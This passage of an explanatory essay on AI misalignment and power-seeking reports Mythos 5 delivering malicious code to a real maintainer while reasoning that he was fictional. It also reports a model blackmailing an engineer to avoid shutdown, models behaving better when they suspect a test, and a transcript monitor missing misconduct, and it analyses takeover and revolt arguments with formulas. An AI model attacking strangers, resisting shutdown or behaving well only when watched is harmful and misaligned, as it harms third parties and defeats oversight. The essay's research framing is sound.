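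Mythos 5 may have thought the people it targeted were characters in the exercise, since it called them "personas". In August, the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by replaying the incident.

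Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran the model from each version for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

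After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed, but its behaviour stayed the same. With all 16 additions, it still prepared or carried out an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it mostly stopped, but it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

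The researchers think Mythos 5 was engaging in motivated reasoning, in which the wish to finish a task shapes the conclusions. For example, the model often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. It also reasoned that an exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise, which assumes that the attack was the intended solution. In some answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. If these were careless mistakes, some would have supported the view that the maintainer was real, but the researchers found no clearly invalid argument for that view. Limited reasoning ability doesn't explain the pattern either, since the model made more of these arguments than less capable models from the same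 company.

One possible cause is a misspecified reward. Rewarding task completion in training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, regardless of the evidence. Another possible cause is that training in good conduct carried over to answering questions but not to long, difficult work. Järviniemi and colleagues could not test either explanation properly because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model. They also relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, which may not be accurate, and studied only cybersecurity exercises.

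Anthropic accepted part of the diagnosis. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task as the two alignment problems behind this incident and several of its own. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems while mistakenly connected to the internet. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. That is reassuring, but it does not show how often models attack when they have the chance, because most of those transcripts probably gave them none. The search may also have missed cases. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the AI monitor that Anthropic runs over past transcripts would probably have missed the behaviour in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's reasoning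 made its actions look justified.

### Good behaviour under observation

A system could also know perfectly well what its developers want, have a different goal, and behave well only while they are watching. During training it would earn the same rewards as a system that shared their goal. Suppose an agent gains g if it breaks a rule unseen and loses c if someone catches it, and it thinks the probability of being watched is p. Breaking the rule pays if

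(1 − p)g > pc, or p < g/(g + c).

If an agent gains 1 by breaking a rule unwatched and loses 9 by breaking it while watched, it breaks the rule only when it puts the chance of being watched below 10%. An obvious test would raise its estimate well above that, and the agent would behave perfectly. An agent that valued the rule itself would keep it however likely it thought it was to be watched. Testers therefore need to know whether a model's conduct changes when it suspects a test.

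Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the other six did so in more than 8%. Anthropic's later models seemed much better, with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree on this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

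A good score can also reflect a lack of opportunity. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero because neither ever delivered malicious code. When GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason it wrote down was a practical obstacle, such as an attack that looked too hard to carry out. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, so only Opus 5.5 gave much reason to expect restraint if attacking became easier.

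Suspecting a simulation can have the opposite effect from suspecting an alignment test. A model that thinks no real people are involved may see no harm in attacking, so a simulated test could exaggerate how badly it would behave in the real world. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. The institute still recommends taking bad behaviour in such tests seriously, because Mythos 5 also wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation when it was dealing with real people.

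None of this shows that the later models were hiding a different goal. A model might behave better in a test because the test reminds it of the rules, even if it had no plan to break them elsewhere. A model's written reasoning could help distinguish hidden goals from this effect, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore putting more work into methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

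### Whether training in good conduct carries over

Developers can try to close these gaps with more training, and Kutasov and colleagues measured how well different kinds work. They used three fictional situations in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

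The researchers then had the AI in the examples explain its values and reasons as well as behave well, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%. They matched that result with a much smaller set of different examples, in which a user faces a moral dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This result is more encouraging because the AI in these conversations faces no temptation itself, so the model was applying what it had learned from giving advice to situations in which it had to act.

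The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Before using each answer, the researchers had Claude rewrite it to fit the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

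The same study found that models trained directly on situations resembling the test did well on it, but not on broader checks of their conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received some of this training and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Such training can make a test misleading without fixing the model, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

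Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who measured how well training carried over to a few situations, while Lindsey was describing Anthropic's wider experience. The situations in Kutasov and colleagues' tests were also fairly easy to recognise as moral dilemmas. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". In the July exercise, by contrast, Mythos 5 faced a long technical problem, and the harm to a stranger came up only as one step in solving it.

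By May 2026 Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it had released since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5, released in June, attacked a stranger's software in July. If it had received the same training, that training did not prevent the attack.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more hopeful evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced each problem, and the improvement carried over to a test that the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But developers can only use this approach on problems they can already measure, and Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements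 would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If rewards for completing tasks led Mythos 5 astray, that would be the most important test.

### How large a difference has to be

Every AI system is probably misaligned to some degree. Thorstad gives the example of a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much, which would hardly be a reason for alarm. Thorstad thinks a much more severe kind of misalignment is needed to explain why a system would disempower humanity, and describes two possibilities.

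In **catastrophic underweighting**, the system considers human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In **rapid swamping**, the system may consider disempowerment very bad, but it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. Let D be how bad the system considers disempowerment, and let G be how much it would gain for its other goals by bringing it about. It prefers disempowerment if

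G > D.

Underweighting makes D too small, and swamping makes G too large. Even the tea enthusiast could become dangerous through swamping. Suppose it values each extra cup at 1 and sets D at 100 billion. If ruling the world would let it make 8 billion people drink one more cup a day, it would gain more than D within two weeks. It would remain harmless if its interest levelled off, so that no amount of tea could be worth more than, say, a million. So we can't judge the danger from the value of a single cup alone. We would also need to know whether that value keeps adding up, and whether the system could ever get enough power for the total to exceed D.

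Thorstad's threshold is permanent disempowerment on a scale that threatens humanity's future. A destructive order could be much less severe than that, and a smaller difference between a system's goals and what people intended might produce it, even if the system had no goal of gaining power over anyone. In the complaints example, the agent suppressed complaints when w was 1 and would have corrected errors when w was 1.2, a difference that decided whether 5,000 people a month kept their payments. In one city, newspapers or courts might notice the mistake. If a hundred governments used the same model for the same job, they would all make the same mistake at once, and each would have lost the complaints that might have revealed it.

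### Understanding a norm and following it

Thorstad doubts that developers will build severely misaligned systems, partly because language models understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad argues that crude goals were a serious danger when programmers had to write them as simple formulas, but that we can't assume an advanced system would need goals in that form. Similarly, any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

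This is a good argument that language models will rarely misunderstand an instruction so badly. But Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do, and Mythos 5's behavior shows that a model's answer to such a question can be a poor guide to its actions. Mythos 5 could state in its output that the attack would harm a real person and then continue attacking. In the blackmail test, one model's reasoning noted that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but the model went ahead because a shutdown would end its ability to pursue its goal. Both models had the relevant moral knowledge. They resembled the complaints agent after the auditor's visit, whose objective included the people it wronged but gave them too little weight.

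A better understanding of morality might even make some failures harder to detect. A simple agent with a bucket on its head can't explain itself, but Mythos 5 could argue plausibly that its victim did not exist. If training rewards task completion regardless of the quality of such arguments, a more capable model may just become better at making excuses.

Some of the evidence supports Thorstad. The explicit ban stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs, so instructions strongly affected it, even if facts about the victim did not. Thorstad also expects goals to misgeneralise less as models train on a wider range of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training improved behaviour in their tests. The attacks were also attempts to solve a single exercise. A model that will harm one stranger to find a flag has given that stranger's interests too little weight, but this is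 far from showing that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger thought in November 2025 that most language models at the time were "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones. The trend since then is mixed. In the 100 scenarios, the rate of attacks rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the rate rose partly because more capable models could overcome the practical obstacles that had stopped earlier ones. It then fell sharply in Anthropic's later models, which were also the most likely to suspect they were being tested.

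## Whether AI systems with goals would seek power over people

An AI system can have a goal that nobody intended without endangering anyone. For example, an agent that collects keys and ignores chests is useless but harmless. Fears of a takeover also depend on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, which would give systems with very different goals a reason to seek it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in 2012 in two claims. According to the **orthogonality thesis**, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent system might care only about calculating the digits of pi. According to the **instrumental convergence thesis**, some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely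 to pursue them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

Bostrom's list of things that would help an agent pursue almost any goal includes survival, keeping its present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, a robot that someone has destroyed can't fetch the coffee, and a system that makes paperclips will probably make fewer if someone changes its goal to getting rid of them. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that Omohundro and Bostrom wrote little about power as such. But most of what they listed either is a form of power or helps an agent get it. Later researchers put power at the centre of the argument.

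The orthogonality thesis is only that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the move from this claim to the claim that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely. A brilliant surgeon could have no interest in whether patients live, but medical schools don't pick their graduates' motives at random, and developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random either.

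For this reason, convergence alone doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Tarsney identifies two further premises. The first is that developers can't be confident, before they release a system, that training has removed any tendency to seek power. The second is that a system with superhuman abilities that did seek power would probably cause a catastrophe. Tarsney examines only whether the tendency exists.

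### Counting the goals that favour open options

Suppose there are four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D. If an agent goes left, it gets A. If it goes right, it can choose later between B, C and D. We know nothing about its goals, so we treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely and ignore ties. There are 24 rankings. A comes top in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by going right. The probability that it goes right is therefore

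18/24 = 3/4.

If one choice leads to m outcomes and another keeps n different outcomes open, an agent that ranks the outcomes at random picks the second with probability n/(m + n). For example, if one choice leads only to being shut down and the other keeps three outcomes open, three-quarters of the possible rankings favour staying switched on.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in 2021, which Thorstad explains and criticises. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The power of a state s is

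Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and the average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

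They then compare two states. If the options available from one include a copy of the options available from the other, perhaps with the states relabelled, the first has at least as much power on most reward functions. They define "most" by shuffling the rewards among the states in every possible way and counting the results. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of options tends to be the best choice, provided the agent can't reach either set by another route. The agent can never leave the shutdown state, so avoiding shutdown is the best choice under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but did not prove it.

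Thorstad shows that the theorem's result depends heavily on how we count states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the example with four outcomes, replacing A with nine kinds of sheep-counting gives twelve outcomes, only three of them outside Dreamland, so the probability that the agent stays out falls from 3/4 to 1/4. If the theorem is a good guide to real agents, developers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead regard one kind of sheep-counting as much like another, we can't predict much about its behavior by counting states, and the argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either.

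A defender could answer that people train agents to deliver parcels or write software, and that for those goals Dreamland is no better than being switched off. This is a good answer, but it relies on knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

Thorstad's other main objection is that we can't learn how an agent came to have its values by shuffling them. Suppose you meet an old lady at a crossing and could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. You value only helping. If we shuffle your values among the four options, a crime ranks highest in three-quarters of cases, the same fraction as before. But nobody would conclude that you had a 75% chance of committing a crime, or that you were lucky to have turned out decent. Thorstad thinks that an intelligent system would likewise learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering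 humanity, even if its training were far from perfect.

How reassuring this is depends on how well training works. The goals of current models are not random, but in the blackmail test described earlier, one model threatened an engineer because a shutdown would have stopped it from pursuing its goal. Bostrom expected this reasoning, and the model followed it even though developers had trained it to behave well.

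### Tarsney's version

Turner and colleagues assume that an agent adds up rewards over time. Tarsney drops this assumption and considers an agent that may have any kind of preferences about final outcomes. The agent faces a decision tree, a branching diagram in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives it a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as a 70% chance of outcome B and a 30% chance of outcome C.

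The agent maximises expected utility. It multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the strategy with the highest total. Tarsney represents our ignorance of its goals by drawing its utilities at random, under three conditions:

- **Symmetry:** swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals, so no outcome is a favourite in advance.
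- **Regularity:** no range of possible utilities has zero probability.
- **Non-uniformity:** the agent almost certainly cares about something, so the probability that it values every outcome equally is zero.

On this approach, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider" and works out what each predicts about a choice between two positions.

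| The first position gives more power if its lotteries... | What a random agent will do |
|---|---|
| include all of the second position's lotteries and some others | It is more likely to choose the first position |
| extend beyond the second position's lotteries in every direction | It is almost certain to choose the first position |
| include a relabelled copy of the second position's lotteries and some others | It is at least as likely to choose the first position |
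| extend in every direction beyond a relabelled copy | It is more likely to choose the first position |

Several items on Bostrom's list fit this scheme. A destroyed agent can't act, so it has only one lottery, while a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing and also has others. Free information can't reduce the range of lotteries either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Resources such as money and energy fit less well, since Tarsney has to assume that they help with every goal.

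These results may look trivial. Gallow warns in *Instrumental Divergence* that if we define power as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then of course everyone has a use for it. Tarsney replies that the results also have implications for agents that must give something up to gain power. If a position would extend an agent's options in every direction, the agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

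The assumption about expected utility is more doubtful. Some researchers argue that any highly optimised agent will behave like an expected utility maximiser, because others could exploit it if it didn't. Tarsney is sceptical of that argument but adopts the assumption because it is standard. Today's language model agents fit the assumption only roughly, since they may abandon a commitment when a summary omits it.

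### Two positions that power cannot rank

In most real choices, an agent gains some abilities and gives up others. Tarsney proves that in such cases we may be unable to say which position a random agent would prefer, however we define power.

In the proof's example, a parliament will pass one of four budgets, and an AI agent can take one of two posts. In the veto post, it can strike out one budget, after which each of the other three has a 1/3 chance of passing. In the sponsor post, it can raise one budget's chance to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. An acceptable budget counts as 1 and an unacceptable one as 0.

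| Agent | Veto post | Sponsor post |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: only one budget is unacceptable | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: only one budget is acceptable | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent vetoes the budget it dislikes and is then certain to be satisfied, while the hard-to-please agent would rather sponsor its favourite. A random agent will therefore probably choose the veto if nearly all possible agents are easy to please, and sponsorship if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations are compatible with Tarsney's three conditions, so no single ranking of the two positions can predict the choice in both. Any definition of power that ranks every pair of positions will therefore sometimes fail to predict what a random agent does.

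The thesis that AI systems with goals would seek power over people has a serious limit, because some changes give an agent more power in one way and less in another. If a company gives an agent control of its warehouses but takes away its internet access, we may have no idea whether the agent would resist unless we know what it is trying to do.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No trade-off remains, because the agent can have whatever it most wants. If we measure utility from 0 to 1, absolute power is worth 1 to every agent, and nearly absolute power is worth almost as much.

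An agent might still decline to try for it. Let v be the value of what it can expect if it leaves things as they are, f the value of its position after a failed attempt, and q its chance of success. It prefers to make the attempt if

q + (1 − q)f > v, or q > (v − f)/(1 − f).

Suppose a successful revolt is worth 1 to an agent and a failed one is worth f = 0.2. If the agent's prospects without revolting are worth 0.6, it will revolt if its chance of success is above 50%. If those prospects are worth 0.9, it needs a chance above 87.5%. An agent that already has most of what it wants therefore has little reason to risk a failed revolt, which suggests that people might lower the danger by making cooperation more rewarding for AI systems.

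Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, in which even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking it is risky and rules out a quiet life. If AI systems enter a world like that, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do. The prediction that they will seek power is therefore strongest for a single system far ahead of everyone else, and much weaker for one system among many with similar abilities.

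Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way. An AI system whose goals conflicted with ours would be competing with us for power, because it could get its way only if we couldn't stop it.

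### From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from what would help agents to what they are likely to do. Thorstad separates three claims that such arguments often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would raise the chance that an agent achieves its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
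- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Goal Realization is easy to accept. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for one of them. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is larger still. Most people want a salary, far fewer would hurt others badly to get rich, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

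The example shows that the inference is invalid, because humans meet the condition in Goal Realization and few of them try to rule anything. It is less useful as evidence about machines, because people's scruples about robbing banks come from evolution and upbringing, while developers are still trying to give AI systems scruples that hold up under pressure. Mythos 5's attack on a stranger showed that a system can recognise that an act is harmful and still carry it out.

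An agent with no scruples may still decide that power isn't worth the effort. Gallow points out that most of us would benefit from being billionaires, but few of us try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by first developing advanced technology, because that would delay the milk.

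Gallow studies a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random, to find out what remains once costs are included. The conditions are a little stronger than Tarsney's. In particular, how much Sia values one outcome is independent of how much it values another. When Sia faces a single choice between two acts, with no later choices, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. In the first example, the probability of going right was 3/4 only because the agent could later choose between B, C and D. If chance made that choice instead, the probability would fall to 1/2.

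Gallow does find three biases when there are more acts or a sequence of choices. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that lead to more choices, and acts that preserve its present desires. These biases can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the probabilities that Sia chooses each one are 38%, 33% and 29%.

The bias towards more choices is also different from a desire to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, if Sia settles on a complete plan at the start, it will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing. Similarly, killing everyone might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other people's decisions constantly force us to make our own. Gallow concludes that these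 biases give at best weak support to the prediction of an existential catastrophe.

The result about single choices offers little comfort, because taking over a country would require a long sequence of choices, and Gallow finds the bias towards keeping options open in such sequences. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming enough. The roulette example is harder to answer. An agent that needed to stay alive to finish its work would refuse to play, but to predict that, we have to assume that its goal takes time.

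Gallow finds keeping one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can either keep its goals and then choose between two prizes, or change its goals in a way that commits it to the first prize. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its goals, so if each result is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will keep its goals two times out of three.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the claim that a rational agent would preserve its goals. An agent is irrational in this sense if it fails to take the means to a goal it still has, so abandoning a goal need not be irrational. Someone who gives up on becoming a pianist, for example, has no reason to regret missing practice afterwards. The natural reply is that the agent decides before its goal changes. An agent that still wants to make paperclips can foresee that the change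 will mean fewer of them, and it counts that as a loss. The dispute matters for safety because developers who discover a bad goal will want to replace it, and an agent with that goal may have a reason to stop them.

### Extreme resources rather than what?

Whether seeking power would lead to catastrophe also depends on how much power would be useful. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that we can't say whether an action promotes a goal until we know what the alternative is. For example, your neighbour Brett might have a reason to cook and eat people whatever his goals are, but only because the alternative is cooking and eating poison. This is worrying only if Brett is likely to face that choice.

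Sharadin applies the same test to the claim that almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. If the alternative is acquiring nothing, the claim is plausible but not very worrying, because an agent will rarely face only those two options. Society could guarantee every agent a basic income so that none of them ever had to choose between the two. If the alternative is acquiring a moderate amount, the claim would be worrying, but it is false for many goals. If you want a stick of gum, a million dollars is no better than one dollar. If you want to belong to the middle class, having a billion dollars would prevent that.

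Bostrom's examples are open-ended goals, which an agent can always achieve to a greater degree. A system that calculates digits of pi, for instance, could always use more computers. Bostrom thought such a system might cooperate with people for a while, but that its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity. Sharadin accepts that agents with open-ended goals could be frightening if seizing resources promoted those goals, but sees no reason to think that most possible goals are open-ended. Even when having extreme resources would promote an open-ended goal, trying to get them might not, because the attempt is harder than a modest one and could fail more disastrously.

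The best reply considers the goals people actually give to machines, rather than counting possible goals. Nobody will pay much for an agent that buys gum. Companies want agents that increase profits, improve software or make discoveries, and none of these goals has an obvious end point. Sharadin's objection about the risks of a large attempt also weakens as an agent becomes more capable, for the same reason that Tarsney's prediction grows stronger. But the objection is still useful to developers, because an agent told to earn £50,000 by Friday has much less reason to seek control of a country than one told to earn as much as possible. It might still seek a little extra money in case something went wrong, though Sharadin thinks such precautionary reasons are probably very weak.

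### Whether an intelligent system would question its goals

So far we have assumed that a system could be clever enough to take over the world and still calculate pi without asking whether that is worth doing. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that this assumption uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say a system would need general intelligence to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If they are right, the two premises concern different kinds of intelligence, and we can't combine them to conclude that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

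General intelligence in people includes the ability to reconsider a task while doing it. An accountant may realise halfway through her career that she would rather teach. It would be odd if a machine understood politics, persuasion and war well enough to defeat us but could not understand the question of whether it should do so.

But understanding the question doesn't guarantee a good answer. A system could use all its intelligence to defend its existing goals instead of questioning them. Mythos 5 did something like this on a small scale when it argued that its victim wasn't real. A system that aims to compute digits of pi could also reflect sincerely and keep that goal, because it would judge every alternative by how many digits it would produce. To rule this out, Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection leads intelligent agents towards goals that are good for people. Some philosophers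 believe that it does, since they think moral truths would motivate anyone who understood them, but this is a controversial view to rely on for protection.

Takeover also may not require the kind of general intelligence that involves reflecting on one's final goals. Human conquerors have been very capable in politics and war without seriously asking whether they should conquer anyone. A machine might likewise need a broad understanding of the world but no more reflection than they did.

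### A system with several goals

Developers train AI systems to be helpful, honest and harmless as well as to complete tasks, so an advanced system would probably have several goals, some of them about people, rather than a single goal like Bostrom's pi calculator. Instrumental convergence still applies to such a system, but it predicts much less on its own, because gaining power may help with one goal and damage another.

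Even a goal that concerns people can favour taking power from them. Imagine an agent that a country has asked to improve public health. It can advise ministers, take control of the hospital budget, or take control of the whole government. The more it controls, the more it can do for health and the less say people have. Let w be the weight that the agent gives to people's say, so that

score = health gain − w × loss of say.

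| Option | Health gain | Loss of say | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise ministers | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Control the hospital budget | 14 | 3 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Control the whole government | 16 | 10 | 16 | 6 | −4 |

In a simple example, an AI agent that cares only about people's health takes over the government. People would live longer, but they would lose their influence over important decisions, and they would be disenfranchised if they couldn't get it back. If the agent also gave some weight to people keeping their influence, it would take over only the hospital budget, and with twice that weight it would only advise. Instrumental convergence explains why the agent can improve health more when it has more control, but not how much weight it gives to people's influence. To estimate that, we have to look at how developers trained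 the agent and how it behaves.

Developers could also give an agent a rule never to take control without permission, however much doing so would improve health. Tarsney notes that if we knew nothing about an agent's preferences, we would have to consider an attraction to power as likely as an aversion to it. Developers can make the aversion more likely by training for it. However, an explicit ban on attacking usually but not always stopped Mythos 5, and that would not be good enough if such a rule were a government's only protection.

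The scores assume that every attempt succeeds. Suppose instead that ministers would willingly hand over the hospital budget, but would switch the agent off if it tried to take over the government and failed, in which case the health gain would be 0. Let q be its chance of success. An agent with no concern for people's say now prefers to try only if

16q > 14, or q > 87.5%.

Below that level, it manages the hospital budget and leaves the government alone, like the agent that gives people's say a weight of 1. Ministers watching the two agents would see no difference until one became powerful enough to expect to win.

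## What it would take to impose and keep an order without human leaders

An AI system could seek and gain a lot of power without ruling anyone. If a program stole a billion pounds, it would have more power, but the people it robbed would still live under the same laws. To rule, it would have to get a population to follow its rules day after day, and it would have to deal with those who refused. Human leaders have always needed the help of many other people to do this.

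### How much power each kind of harm would take

Arguments for instrumental convergence concern what philosophers call power-to, the capacity to do things, while domination concerns power over other people. Bales warns against inferring the second from the first. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and gain power-to, but patients don't lose any, and some live longer and so have more time to use theirs. So even if AI systems acquire enormous power-to, it doesn't follow that people lose power.

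One way to fill the gap is to show that an AI system would benefit from controlling people. Human labour might help with its goals, and people left to themselves might switch it off or build a competitor. But these reasons apply only within a range of ability that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A system below the zone is too weak to control people. A system above it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from anyone, so it would gain nothing by giving people orders. If the zone exists and AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through it. But it may not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too capable to benefit from doing so. Domination could also last only until the system outgrew its need for people.

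Even inside the zone, force may be a poor method. Countries often trade for what they want, since war is expensive even for the winner. People attacked by an AI system would fight back, helped by any other AI systems they controlled or could ally with. The attacker might do better by paying wages. Bales accepts that economic pressure can also control people, but a proponent of the argument would then need to explain why these particular dealings would leave them worse off.

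The other way to fill the gap is through resources. A system could take most of what people live on without controlling anyone, whether or not it was in the Goldilocks zone. But it would need a motive for taking so much, and Bales thinks the danger comes mainly from broadly scoped goals, which are open-ended and cover long periods and large scales.

| Harm | What AI systems would need | What might prevent it |
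|---|---|---|
| Domination | Enough power to control people, and a use for their work or a reason to fear them | Trade works better than force, or the systems have no need of people |
| Incapacitation | Control of most of what people live on, or very intrusive control of people themselves | Systems with modest goals take modest amounts |
| Disenfranchisement | More influence over civilisation than all human institutions | Systems with modest goals have little reason to steer civilisation |

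The requirements rise steeply with the scale of the harm. A system might need to control only a city's police and payments to dominate its workers, but it would have to overcome or outgrow every government, including those with nuclear weapons, to remove humanity's say over the future. Bales suggests that even selfish AI systems might leave people the Earth and take only the rest of the galaxy, partly because people could retaliate.

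Even AI systems with modest ambitions could be dangerous in some cases. Many of them could together use up what people need, and if seizing control were easy enough, a coalition of them might agree to do it and share the benefits. Bales concludes that if AI systems became far more capable than people and pursued power without limit, there would be a fairly strong case that they would radically disempower humanity, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative.

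### Why human rulers need other people

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt distinguished power, which draws people to work with a government, from violence, which tries to force them to, as the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* explains. A ruler who turns to violence still needs people willing to carry it out, and even one who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Arendt wrote that "no government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed", in a passage reproduced in the Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013).

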